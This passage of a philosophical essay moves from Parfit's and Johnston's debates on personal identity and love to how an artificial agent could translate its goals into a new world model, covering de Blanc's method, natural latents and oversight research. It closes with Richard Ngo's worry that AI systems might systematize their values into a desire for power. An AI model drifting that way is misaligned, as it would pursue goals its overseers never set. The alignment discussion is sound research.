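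Next, imagine that surgeons replace some proportion of Tom's cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. If they replace none, the man who wakes up is Tom. If they replace all of them, he is in the same position as the man on Mars, and we can suppose for now that he is only a replica. Parfit concludes that in some of the cases in between, the question of whether the man is Tom has no answer. If it always had one, there would be some number of cells that the surgeons could replace without killing Tom, although replacing just a few more would kill him. Nobody could ever discover this number, because the man who woke up would always believe that he was Tom. Even when the question has no answer, we would still know everything that had happened, just as someone who has replaced half the components of an audio system knows all about it without deciding whether to call it the same system.

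Parfit uses a different operation to show that identity is not what matters. Suppose that Tom's body is failing, and that surgeons have two healthy bodies just like his, with empty skulls. Some people have lost the use of half their brain and changed very little. So if the surgeons moved one half of Tom's brain into one of the bodies and destroyed the other half, Tom would survive, provided that each half could support his mental life by itself. Now suppose that they move both halves, and two men wake up. *Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk 2022) calls them Lefty and Righty. They can't both be Tom, because they are two people and he is one, and nothing could make him one of them rather than the other. So neither man is Tom. Yet Lefty is related to Tom exactly as he would have been if Righty had never woken up, and in that case Tom would have survived.

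Parfit infers that people have reason to care about what Lefty has in both cases. This is mostly psychological *connectedness*, meaning direct links such as memories and intentions, and psychological *continuity*, meaning overlapping chains of such links. He compares our interest in identity to a belief in an imaginary community where all children are twins and a child whose twin dies suffers psychological damage. Parents there think it very important for each child to have a twin. When some children are born as triplets, they have no twins, but only because each has two siblings, so their parents have nothing to worry about. The children only ever needed at least one sibling. Similarly, Parfit thinks what matters is that at least one future person will continue one's mental life.

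These relations come in degrees, unlike identity. In another series of cases, the surgeons replace more and more of the patient's cells with cells like Greta Garbo's, until the result is a replica of Garbo. If Tom were the patient, Nadia would have no reason to love the replica, but there is no particular cell whose replacement should end her love for the patient. Her love could weaken gradually along the series if it depended on the patient's connectedness to Tom, but if it depended on whether the patient was Tom, she would need a yes-or-no answer that doesn't always exist under her new ontology.

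Parfit writes mainly about the special concern people have for their own futures. Nadia's concern for Tom is different, because she doesn't expect to have his experiences, and if he divided, she would have to work out how to live with two men who each believed he was married to her.

### Warmth and moving particles

Before she worries about surgery, Nadia has to decide whether to keep loving Tom. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, proposes that when X turns out to be made of Y, we should by default feel about Y the way we felt about X.

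Yudkowsky's main example is about people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world outside them to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. Then scientists discover that heat is disordered kinetic energy, the random jostling of particles. Imagining particles bumping into each other gives these people no sense of warmth, however fast the particles move. Yudkowsky recommends that they conclude that the bath is as warm as it ever was and that they now know what its warmth consists of, rather than despair that the universe contains no real heat. People's emotions attach automatically to the mental pictures they were born with, and it would be strange to demand that physics match those pictures at the lowest level. He suggests that they practise imagining warmth whenever they imagine the particles. Nobody feels cheated on learning that a sock is woven thread, because it is easy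 to see how thread makes up a sock.

Functional recovery would work poorly for these people. If they ask what warmth is for, they may answer that it relaxes the muscles. A massage could do that too, but they did not want warmth as a means to relaxation. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they would ask what warmth is made of, and the answer would not include massage.

The rule can also carry an attachment to one individual, though the warmth example doesn't show this, because warmth is a general quality. The rule can do so because composition also relates particular things to particular things. A sock consists of certain threads, and another sock from the same factory consists of different ones, even if it keeps a foot just as warm. In the same way, the man in the kitchen consists of that body and those thoughts, and a duplicate would consist of others. Someone else might serve the same purpose for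 Nadia, but he would not have the same body, so under the rule she should go on loving the man in the kitchen rather than look for a substitute.

Keeping track of Tom over the years is harder. His cells are replaced over time, so some of the matter in his body today was not there at the wedding. To apply the rule, Nadia needs to know what makes him the same person over time, and reductionists disagree about that. If it is the continued life of one brain, the rule picks out Tom and excludes the duplicate, but if it is psychological continuity, however produced, the duplicate has as good a claim as Tom. Nadia can use the rule with either theory to work out whom to love, but she has to get the theory from somewhere else.

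She also has to decide how much of her old theory to keep. Yudkowsky imagines people who thought heat was a fluid called caloric and believed this fluid was what was good about warmth. When they learn there is no such fluid, they could look for whatever most resembles it, perhaps electricity. He thinks it makes more sense to go back to the feeling they had about warmth before they theorised about it, and attach that feeling to what warmth really is. (He says much the same to people who based their morality on a god.) Nadia's belief in souls was probably like the belief in caloric. She fell in love with a funny, patient man and thought of the soul as an explanation of what he was, so she doesn't need to search her new theory for whatever most resembles a soul.

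Yudkowsky admits that an agent who drops the value is just as consistent as one who keeps it. He compares someone confused about heat with two agents who aren't. One has erased all its feelings about warmth, and the other values the motion of particles as people used to value warmth. Neither wants to become like the other, so wanting to be consistent gives the confused person no reason to imitate one rather than the other. Yudkowsky can only appeal to that person's intuitions and suggest that it isn't very sensible to end up valuing nothing.

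So Nadia could say, without logical error, that she had loved a soul, that there was no soul, and that she therefore loved nobody. But her conclusion needs the extra premise that only a soul is worth loving, which she didn't learn from neuroscience. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the claim that there is "really no such thing as heat". It sounds like physics, but it is effectively a prescription for how to feel about a universe made of particles.

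The Arbital page also describes a way to test a proposed translation, which is to ask what you would have valued if you had grown up knowing the facts and nobody had ever suggested that they were upsetting. If Nadia's parents had been neurologists, she would presumably still have fallen in love with Tom. The test is less helpful about duplicates. If she had grown up in a city where everyone commuted by teletransporter, she might kiss the man who stepped out of the machine each evening without hesitation.

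### Parfit's argument from below and Johnston's reply

Even if Nadia keeps loving Tom, she may wonder whether it should still matter to her that he is Tom. Parfit argues that it should not:

1. A person's survival is nothing over and above some other facts, such as facts about the continuity of body and mind.
2. When a fact is nothing over and above some others, it has no importance of its own, and only those others can matter.
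3. So personal identity does not matter in itself. Whatever does matter must be among the facts that make it up.

The philosopher Mark Johnston called this an argument "from below". He answered with one "from above", which holds that even if the lower-level facts are unimportant in themselves, they can get importance from a higher-level fact they make up. It may not matter in itself whether Tom's brain keeps working, but it matters greatly if his survival consists in that.

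Yudkowsky's rule is also an argument from above. If we argued from below about the bath, we would conclude that its warmth was worthless, because the random motion of particles does not seem lovely in itself. Kowalczyk gives a similar example. Suppose that pain turned out to be the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. Other fibres are much the same, but slightly thicker because they are coated in myelin. Whether a fibre has this coating seems trivial, but after the discovery we would care about it, because it would help to distinguish pain from something else.

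Johnston also objected that Parfit's second premise would imply that nothing matters, if everything consists of particles and the facts about particles don't matter in themselves. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* explains that Johnston thought a thing's value need not be the sum of the values of whatever makes it up. A painting can be valuable for its own sake even if its paint and canvas are not, and people who treasure the museum's Vermeer already value it in this way.

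These arguments rested on a more general view that Johnston called *minimalism*. He thought that ordinary practice had given "no crucial hostages to metaphysical fortune" (quoted by Kowalczyk). On this view, Nadia's love never depended on her belief in souls, even if she would once have said that it did. When she loses that belief, she can go on loving without putting anything in the soul's place. In *Reasons and reductionism*, Johnston (1992) accepted that the boundaries people care about may follow their practical concerns rather than divisions in nature. But he thought such boundaries are "as 'deep' as anything ever gets" if those concerns stand up to criticism.

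Minimalism is plausible in Nadia's case, since people who stop believing in souls do not usually stop loving their families. It is less plausible for a widow who expects to meet her husband again in heaven, because her plans and part of her comfort may have depended on what kind of thing he was. Bělohrad (2014), in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, disagrees with Johnston more generally. He argues that we need a metaphysical theory to justify concerns that involve identity, such as concern for oneself.

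Parfit agreed that the lowest-level facts are not always the ones that matter, and replied by limiting his second premise. His argument applies only when the higher-level fact is *merely conceptual* in relation to the lower-level ones. If we know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then learn that there is a copse on the hill, we have learned something about the word "copse" and nothing more about the trees. Parfit thinks persons are like the copse. If we knew everything about the continuity of Tom's body and mind, and understood what a person is, we could work out whether he would survive. But we could not work out everything important about Tom from the movements of his particles and the meanings of our words, so the argument does not imply that nothing matters. Parfit could also accept Yudkowsky's rule about heat, since nobody could discover that heat is the motion of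 particles just by thinking about the word "heat".

Parfit argues that if identity is merely conceptual in this sense, people who care about it for its own sake are treating language as more important than reality. A patient who will never regain consciousness may still have a beating heart. If the heartbeat does no good to the patient or anyone else, it can't become important just because it lets us describe the patient as alive.

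He applies the same reasoning to surgery. In his example, all of Tom's brain cells have a fatal defect, and surgeons can replace them with healthy replicas. They could replace a hundredth of the brain in each of a hundred operations, or remove all the old cells before putting in any new ones. On a view that ties survival to the brain, Tom survives the first procedure and dies in the second. But the man who wakes up has the same new cells in both cases. Only the order of the surgeons' work differs, and it is hard to believe that this should decide whether Nadia's husband is still alive.

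Johnston answered in 2010 that reductionism is not a conceptual truth. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* concludes that Parfit's reply to Johnston fails, because Parfit had conceded that evidence of reincarnation would have supported belief in something like a soul. That conclusion seems hasty, since Parfit's claim is about someone who has no false beliefs about what persons are. We may need evidence to rule out souls, but once we have ruled them out, the step from facts about continuity to facts about survival could still be conceptual. Kowalczyk has a better objection, which is that even without souls, the laws connecting continuity with persons need not be about language, since choosing a word does not bring a person into existence. Parfit would presumably say that nothing new comes into existence, any more than a copse does when we learn the word for it. They disagree about whether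 a person adds as little to the underlying facts as a copse does.

The Buddhist version of reductionism avoids the problem of singling out persons unfairly, because it treats everything made of parts as a useful fiction. But the ring, the Vermeer and All Souls are then fictions too, and Nadia still has to decide how to feel about her spouse if persons are useful fictions.

Even if Parfit is right, Nadia doesn't have to accept the duplicate. According to the argument from below, she should set aside the question of who is Tom and ask which of the underlying facts matter in themselves. One such fact is that the body in the kitchen has been beside her for years, and the duplicate's has not. This is a fact about the past, not about how a name is used, and she can care about it directly. Grau quotes Robert Nozick's remark that one loves the particular person one "actually encountered". Parfit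 thinks this preference for the original is a mistake, but he needs a further argument to show it. His example of the two brain operations doesn't show this, because the histories in it differ only in the order of a few surgical steps, and both men have the body Nadia has known all along.

### Two successors

When Tom divides, Nadia's interest in the past does not help her choose between Lefty and Righty. Each has half of the brain that was at the wedding, and their memories of the wedding come from that brain in the usual way. They have the same past up to the division, like the two rings in Matthes's world of splitting objects.

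She could love both men, or only whichever is closer to Tom, as Nozick's theory of identity suggests. Or she could decide that Tom is gone and mourn him. The table shows whom she would love under each policy, depending on how the surgery turns out.

| Policy | Only Lefty wakes up | Both wake up, equally like Tom | Both wake up, but Lefty has more of Tom's memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love both | Lefty | Lefty and Righty | Lefty and Righty |
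| Follow the closest continuer | Lefty | Neither | Lefty |
| Count division as a loss | Lefty | Neither | Neither |

Yudkowsky's rule naturally leads to loving both men. In his harder version of the heat example, people valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as one thing, then learned that the two are physically different. By default, both kinds inherit the old value, though on reflection people might come to feel differently about one of them. The comparison is imperfect, because peppers and fires were always two things and Tom was one man. But Parfit's argument also supports loving both, since each man has everything that would have been enough if he had woken up alone.

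Nadia still has to decide how much to value each man. Suppose she used to give Tom's being alive a value of 10. She could give each man 5, but then she would care only half as much about Lefty as she would have if Righty had died on the operating table. She could treat the men as Parfit treats siblings, and give 10 to at least one of them being alive. That may suit Tom, who wanted his life to go on, but it implies that Nadia loses nothing if Righty dies a year later, and someone who loved Righty would hardly agree. Her remaining option is to give each man the full 10. The total is then 20, which might seem to give her a reason to have a healthy Tom divided. She can resist this in the way Nebel's object-affecting conservative resists making more sculptures, by caring about each person who exists without seeing a reason to create others for their own sake.

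The second policy is based on Nozick's 1981 *closest continuer* theory. Roughly, a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it grew out of the earlier one, is closely enough related to it, and is more closely related to it than anything else is. The theory suits an attachment to a particular thing because there is never more than one successor. It might also help the fellow of All Souls if the reformer separated the buildings from the fellowship, because she could ask which remained closer to the old college. But when two candidates tie, neither is the successor. Kowalczyk cites Nozick for the view that the original person then ceases to exist and two new people take his place.

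Nozick's theory has odd results as a guide to love. Suppose Nadia is sitting beside Lefty when he wakes up and asks for her. Whether he is Tom depends on what is happening to Righty in the next room, even though that changes nothing about Lefty or his past. A very small difference between the men can also matter too much. If remembering one more holiday than Righty makes Lefty closer to Tom, Lefty gets all her love and Righty gets none. The theory might still be right about who is Tom, but Nadia has little reason to use it to decide whom she cares about.

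If she counts every division as a loss, she at least takes seriously that she married one man and that neither of these two is him. But she would have been overjoyed to see Lefty if Righty had died, so this policy gives her some reason to hope, before the surgery, that one of the operations will fail. She would also have to hold a funeral for Tom, which would bewilder both men, since they remember making promises to her and intend to keep them.

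Some philosophers would say that nobody is lost. Kowalczyk explains that David Lewis thought two people had shared one body all along, until the surgery. Nadia would then have married two men without knowing it. Johnston (2024), in *Surviving Death, Again*, objects that the number of people at a given time should depend only on what has happened by then. It would be strange if an operation this year could settle how many men Nadia married ten years ago. *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death* reports that Johnston allowed, in his 2010 book, that a person might survive as both of the people who result from division. According to Kowalczyk, he compared this to the way the tiger survives in both Bengal and Sumatra. On that view, Nadia would be loving Tom by loving both men. But the tiger is a species with many members. If Tom is like that, Nadia's love begins to resemble the love that worried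 Williams, which was for Mary Smith as a type and only secondarily for any one woman.

Loving each man in full seems the best of the three policies, because it does not make Nadia's concern for one man depend on the other's bad luck. It still does not preserve everything she had. Parents can love twins without loving either less, but Nadia had a marriage with one man, and two men now expect to come home to it. She may reasonably grieve for that marriage even though she has no dead husband to mourn.

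### Personites

Some ontologies include many more than two candidates. On the *worm theory*, a person extends through time as a road extends through space. The man Nadia sees in the kitchen is only today's part of Tom, who is a "worm" made of such parts, or *stages*, from the beginning of his life to the end. Worm theorists in Lewis's tradition say that a person is a series of psychologically connected stages that isn't part of any longer such series. But if the whole series exists, so do shorter stretches of it, such as the one that ends at noon tomorrow. Johnston calls these *personites*. Eric Olson independently raised similar difficulties in 2010.

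If we count only stretches of whole days, a life of 30,000 days contains about 450 million (30,000 × 30,001 ÷ 2), including the whole life. If Tom married on his 10,000th day, about 200 million of these (10,000 × 20,001) include the wedding, and 10,000 of those end on each day that follows.

If Tom had died at noon tomorrow, the personite that ends then would have been a whole person. The actual personite is just like that person from the inside and differs only in what comes after it. So if persons deserve moral consideration, it seems that personites do too. Kowalczyk gives the example of Mark, who works hard at Hungarian for a month before spending the summer in Budapest. Many of Mark's personites do the studying and end before the trip. It would be wrong to force a crowd of people to work for a month so that someone else could enjoy a holiday, and Mark seems to be doing something very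 similar. *Self-Making and Subpeople* (2022) lists grief, punishment and reward among the practices that these shorter-lived beings threaten. If Nadia loves everything person-like that was present at the wedding, it seems she should mourn 10,000 of them every morning.

Yudkowsky's rule doesn't solve this by itself, because under it she should feel about the stages as she felt about Tom, but it doesn't specify how to group them. Her situation is still easier than it was with Lefty and Righty, because the candidates in the kitchen don't compete for her attention. If she makes breakfast for Tom today, she makes it for every personite that includes today. She has to distinguish between them only when something good for one part of his life is bad for another, or when she asks who has died.

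Kowalczyk defends the ordinary answer, that Tom is the whole series, with another argument from above. He argues that being the longest connected series can matter because it is part of what makes something a person, even though it may seem unimportant in itself. He compares personites to all of a cat except its tail. That part is very like a whole cat that has no tail, but nobody concludes that a cat with a tail is two cats. This is a good reply to the charge that Nadia has millions of husbands, though it relies on the kind of reasoning that Parfit rejected.

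Others would change the theory of persons. Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, thinks the argument succeeds against the worm theory but not against the *stage theory*. On the stage theory, a person is a single momentary stage and will exist tomorrow by being suitably related to a stage that exists then. Kowalczyk objects that the stage theory still includes all the same worms and merely uses the word "person" for something else. According to *Self-Making and Subpeople*, people's beliefs about themselves help determine where they begin and end. If that is right, Nadia could not settle which candidate was Tom by examining her own attachment, because the answer would depend partly on what Tom believed about himself.

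Kowalczyk also suggests restating everyday commitments so that it makes no difference how stages are grouped. A promise would bind any later stage that is psychologically continuous with the stage that made it. Nadia could likewise love whichever later stages continue the ones she has known, whether they belong to one worm or to several. She would then love both Lefty and Righty after a division. To exclude the duplicate, she would have to require that the continuity come about normally, through Tom's brain.

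Johnston no longer thinks that people can safely ignore metaphysics here. He now argues that reductionism makes ethical life incoherent, partly because of personites, and that it leaves out a further fact. In his view, each of us is essentially an *embodied will*, a conscious subject who can act on what he or she values and who lasts through time. Such a will does not exist separately from its embodiment, so it is not the soul that Nadia used to believe in. But if he is right, there is one enduring Tom, and the stretches of his life are not rivals to him.

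If reductionism had such consequences, that would be a reason to want Johnston's view to be true, but not evidence that there are embodied wills. Kowalczyk thinks the early Johnston was closer to the truth. He finds a different question more troubling, which is why it should matter whether a burden and the benefit that makes up for it fall within one person's life rather than within some other collection of stages. He points out that the question would remain even if people were immaterial souls, since we could still ask why it matters that the same soul receives both. Nadia's old theory gave her one enduring thing to love, but it did not explain why it should matter that it was the same thing.

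## An artificial agent translating its goals into a new model

Nadia had no set procedure for finding Tom in her new ontology. She had to compare theories of persons and decide which fitted her attachment. The programmers of an artificial agent would need to write a procedure in advance, and de Blanc published the first formal proposal for one in 2011. It matches the states of a new model to those of an old one by how they behave, so nobody has to say what a valued thing was for. It might therefore work for the attachments where functional recovery fails.

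### De Blanc's method

De Blanc works with a simple kind of ontology called a *finite state model*. The world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent performs one of a fixed set of actions, the world moves to another state or stays where it is, and the agent receives one of a fixed set of observations. Two kinds of matrix describe the whole model:

- For each action x, the matrix Tˣ has a column for every state. The column lists the probabilities of the states that may follow if the agent performs x there.
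- The matrix A also has a column for every state, which lists the probabilities of the observations the agent may receive there.

When the agent replaces its old model O₀ with a new one, O₁, its actions and observations stay the same, because its body hasn't changed. But O₁ has different hidden states, and the agent's utility function U doesn't assign numbers to them.

De Blanc's solution is a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over the old ones. Suppose φ takes some new state to old state 1 with probability 0.7 and to old state 2 with probability 0.3. If the agent valued state 1 at 10 and state 2 at 0, it now values the new state at 7. In general, the value of a new state t is

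(U∘φ)(t) = Σₛ φ(s | t) × U(s).

He wants φ to meet three conditions:

1. It depends only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled their states.
2. If the models are *isomorphic*, meaning that they differ only in their labels, φ pairs each new state with an exact counterpart.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ comes close to such a pairing.

The last condition matters most in practice, since an agent has no reason to adopt a new model that only relabels the old one. De Blanc expects the condition to apply because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

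To find φ, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old states to the new ones. It need not be an exact inverse. To test the two maps together, we translate a new state into O₀, use O₀ to predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back into O₁. The result should match the prediction we get directly from O₁. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predicted observations should also match.

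De Blanc measures any mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q). This is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same, and it grows as Q gives less probability to things that P treats as likely. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. He then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each observation term, which makes the sizes of the matrices incompatible. The version above follows the paper's explanation in words.)

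De Blanc imagined that, before switching an agent on, programmers would write a utility function for one ontology they understood and automatically translate it into every other ontology the agent might adopt. He called the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and left open what to do when an agent's sensors change or its model is continuous.

### The corridor with an extra square

His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

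De Blanc searched for good maps with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small improvements. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
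| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is also the translated utility function of an agent that valued only that row's old square, at 1. The bottom row is therefore the result for de Blanc's agent, which now values new square 5 at 1 and every other square at 0. It should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

Now suppose the agent valued old square 2 as a particular, because it first met its owner there. The second row applies, so new square 2 is worth 1 and the new middle square is worth 0.503. But the meeting took place on only one square, so no other square in the corridor even partly preserves what the agent valued.

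The half comes from two ways of describing the old square, which was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits square 2 and the second fits square 3, and the map gives some weight to both. The agent would therefore slightly prefer a guaranteed place on the middle square, worth 0.503, to a coin toss between squares 2 and 4, worth 0.5 on average, even though nothing about its attachment to the meeting place supports that preference.

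Even the extra 0.003 doesn't reflect any feature of the corridor. If we swap left and right throughout, each term in de Blanc's quantity either keeps its value or trades places with another, so the mirror image of his solution, in which the middle square is worth 0.496, is exactly as good. He also observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the ends, but the middle square in the new model returns as itself with a probability of only 0.276.

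The agent could do better by consulting its own past. If it had reached the meeting by taking one step right from the left end, the meeting was on new square 2, and if it had taken two steps left from the right end, the meeting was on new square 3. The woman who traced her father's light to Venus similarly used better astronomy to work out what she had encountered. De Blanc's φ doesn't use this evidence, because it compares the two models as wholes and not the agent's route through them. One online critic similarly argued that evidence strong enough to overturn an ontology usually suggests how the old states correspond to the new ones. Relativity, for example, gave physicists a rule for combining velocities as well as a limit on them.

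### Two statues that a model treats alike

The corridor at least has ends that look different. The difficulty is worse when nothing in a model's structure distinguishes the cherished thing from another. Suppose that a house is on fire, and two identical bronze statues stand at the left and right ends of a shelf. The agent can carry out only one. It cherishes the statue that its owner's father made, and values the rescue of that statue at 1 and the rescue of the other at 0. Its old model has four states:

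| State | Result of carrying out the left statue | Result of carrying out the right statue |
|---|---|---|
| X: the cherished statue is on the left | C | D |
| Y: the cherished statue is on the right | D | C |
| C: the cherished statue is safe outside | C | C |
| D: the other statue is safe outside | D | D |

X looks the same as Y to the agent, and C looks the same as D. But the agent remembers that the cherished statue is on the left, so it believes it is in X and carries the left statue out.

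It then adopts a new physics, whose model has four states with the same pattern, X′, Y′, C′ and D′. A map that depends on structure alone can't preserve the preference:

1. If we swap X with Y and C with D in the old model, every entry in the table stays correct, and so do the observations.
2. The swap therefore changes only labels. By de Blanc's first condition, it must leave φ unchanged.
3. So whatever weight φ gives to C for some new state, it must give the same weight to D.
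4. In C′ the agent sees one statue outside, which it also sees in C and D but not in X or Y. So φ must take C′ to C and D with a weight of one half each. The same is true of D′.
5. The translated value of C′ is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and so is that of D′.

The agent no longer cares which statue it saves.

This result conflicts with de Blanc's second condition. The two models are isomorphic, so φ should pair each new state with a single old one. But the models' structure gives no reason to pair C′ with C rather than D. His conditions therefore conflict whenever a model has this kind of symmetry.

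The quantity he minimises is 0 for each of the pairings and 16 bits for the map with equal weights, one bit for every combination of four states, two actions and two directions of translation. A hill-climbing program that found the minimum would therefore settle on one pairing or the other by chance. If it settled on the wrong one, the agent would carry out the wrong statue with complete confidence.

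The critic who thought the evidence would suggest a mapping also proposed choosing among translations using a general preference for utility functions that are smooth, simple and unchanged by the symmetries of the model. The symmetry requirement is sensible for an agent that should treat all gold coins alike, but by design it would remove an agent's attachment to a particular thing.

### Adding a record of where the statue came from

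The symmetry disappears if the old and new models both include some trace of the statue's past. Suppose the cherished statue has a foundry label on its base and the other does not. The agent can then distinguish X from Y and C from D. The correct pairing still scores 0, but the reversed pairing scores infinity because it assigns zero probability to an observation that is certain. So φ maps C′ to C, and the agent keeps its whole preference.

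A label can identify the cherished statue only through its connection with the past. Suppose the agent realises that somebody could peel the label off and stick it on the other statue. Its model must then include separate states for where the label is and where the cherished statue is. If we swap the statues in the model but leave the label in place, nothing the agent could observe changes, so the symmetry returns. To break it again, the model must include an earlier state, such as the day when the cherished statue left the foundry with the label on it. The swap would then change which state follows that one.

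The new model must also contain such a history. If it has no label and no foundry, we can apply the swap to C′ and D′ directly, and they must receive the same value however much history the old model contained. A new model could easily lack both by accident. Programmers often want the smallest model that predicts future observations accurately, and such a model merges states that will never lead to different observations. With such a model, the museum staff who had lost their inventory could not represent the belief that one of their two pictures was the Vermeer.

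### Why the atoms cannot serve as the record

On the standard interpretation of quantum theory, particles of one kind lack the individual identity the agent would need to distinguish the original statue from a copy by its particular atoms. If that interpretation is right, the atoms can't serve as a permanent record of which statue is the original.

*Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2000) introduces the idea with two particles and two boxes. In classical physics, there are four equally likely arrangements: both particles in the left box, both in the right, or one in each, which can happen in two ways. The chance of finding one in each box is therefore a half. In quantum theory, exchanging the particles does not produce a new arrangement. Bosons, one class of particles, have only three arrangements, so if these are equally likely, the chance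 falls to a third. Fermions, the other class, have only one arrangement, with a particle in each box.

More generally, if we swap particles of the same kind in the mathematical description of a system, no observation can ever reveal the difference. The physicist Hermann Weyl wrote that "even in principle one cannot demand an alibi of an electron", and compared such particles to twins, Mike and Ike, neither of whom could ever establish which one he was.

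This resembles the swap of the two statues, except that the symmetry comes from nature rather than a programmer. Swapping an atom in the original statue with an atom of the same isotope and in the same state in the copy would not produce a new physical situation in which the original was slightly less original. So "the same atoms" does not distinguish one statue from the other.

Not everyone accepts that the particles lack identity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can also regard them as individuals that can occupy only certain joint states, which explains the counting equally well. *Identical Quantum Particles, Entanglement and Individuality* (2019) also challenges the standard view, because it conflicts with what "particle" means in ordinary language and in classical physics. But if particles have identities that no observation can reveal, an agent still cannot use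 those identities to find the statue.

The agent can follow the statue as a whole. The original and the copy occupy different places, and as long as nobody melts them together, the agent can trace each lump of bronze back along its path. Because that path is the history of a large object, the agent can describe it without naming individual atoms.

### Translating concepts since 2011

Eight years after de Blanc's paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019) still treated translation between models as an unsolved problem, especially when the objects people value are missing from the better model. Much of the later work studies when a concept in one model is sure to have a counterpart in another. This work is mostly about general concepts, but it also has implications for particular things.

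Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations but explain them by different hidden variables. Suppose the first agent's variable accounts for everything the observations have in common, so that once we know the variable, neither observation helps us predict the other. Suppose also that the second agent's variable can be worked out from either observation alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first variable then determines the second. For example, we can work out the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any sizeable chunk of it. So any model that fully explains why distant chunks resemble each other must contain the temperature, however it describes the gas.

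In this example, the two observations are the shelf on Monday and the shelf on Friday, and nobody has moved the statues. We want to translate the variable for which end of the shelf holds the original. If the label survives, we can read the answer from the shelf on either day, and any new model that accounts for the connection between the two days must contain that information too. If a worn label gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time, each observation leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, and the theorem guarantees the translation to within about 0.16 bits.

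Without a label, each shelf leaves a full bit of uncertainty, and there is no guarantee because the theorem has to allow for a model that contains only Friday's shelf. As the proof shows, that model trivially accounts for whatever Friday has in common with Monday. It is like the museum ontology that described only the paintings' present features. Wentworth and Lorell also mention systems in which one component stays fixed while everything else gets scrambled, and the fixed component translates reliably. A lasting label is such a component, but an origin that has left no trace is not, because it cannot be inferred from the later observation.

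*Condensation*, a theory that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, has a similar aim. According to *Elementary condensation*, its main claim is roughly that there is a right answer to which concepts a body of data contains, and that agents who organise the data well enough will agree on it. But *Condensation and relevance* points out that, like natural latents, the theory assumes the agents already share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. This assumption helps with identifying particular things, because shared readings can distinguish two statues that structure can't, as long as at least one reading differs between them.

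*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) comes closer to translating values. The paper is about how to interpret people's feedback on the behaviour of AI systems that they do not fully understand. In its framework, a person's ontology describes each course of events by a list of *features*, each with a strength. The value she places on the events is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much she likes that feature. If every feature in her ontology is a weighted sum of features in the AI's ontology, her values translate exactly into the AI's ontology.

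This framework can represent valuing a particular object, but only if the new ontology has the right features. Suppose a woman cares about the feature "the original survives", and the new ontology has the features "the left statue survives", "the right statue survives" and "the original was on the left". Together these determine whether the original survives, but no weighted sum of them gives the answer, because the left statue's survival should count only if the original was on the left. The new ontology needs a feature that already combines a statue's history with its survival.

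Lang and Forré exclude attachments of this kind in one of their examples. A robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid and presses a button. The grid looks the same when rotated or reflected, and they assume that the person watching doesn't care about its orientation. This reduces sixteen states to three. The assumption is reasonable for someone who wants a button pressed, but it would be wrong for someone who cherished the top left square because of something that had happened there.

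Another approach tries to avoid translation. Programmers would design the agent to keep its preferences in everyday terms and use physics only for prediction, as Dai thinks people already do. In an online debate about utility functions, a defender of this approach said that caring about people involves having a model of what a person is, and that whatever fits the model counts as a person. But that model describes a kind of thing, so the duplicate of Tom would fit it as well as Tom does.

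The post *Pointing to a Flower* starts with a boundary around one particular flower in a low-level physical model and asks how to follow that flower afterwards. One candidate definition is the contents of the cell membranes that enclose DNA matching the DNA inside the original boundary, plus anything within a few microns. The post's counterexample is expansion microscopy, a laboratory technique that can enlarge a flower and burst its cells while leaving it the same flower. The definition also fails for organisms with identical DNA, so it would not have distinguished the dog Missy from her clone. The post then looks for a more general way to draw an object's boundary, based on the idea that distant parts of the world are independent once we know some summary of the object. In the comments, a contributor added that the approach would still work if the low-level physics changed from classical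 to quantum.

That is the most promising approach for the ring or the statue, because it starts from the thing itself and not from a description that a copy could satisfy. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows how much of an individual can be lost when the translation relies on a description. It divides an agent's identity into items such as its name, role and goals, and restates each as a condition on the underlying software. For example, an agent can count as having the name "Alice" if the word "Alice" appears in the instructions given to the language model. This may be what an engineer needs to check, but two copies running on the same instructions would both pass.

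### Alice, Bob and people in general

An agent that starts to reason in more abstract terms can also lose its attachment to an individual without giving up any belief about that individual. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, describes one such process, in which an agent comes to represent its values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest example is a utilitarian who starts with many ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. Ngo worries that advanced AI systems might systematize acceptable values into dangerous ones, for example by turning curiosity and a liking for useful tools into a desire for power.

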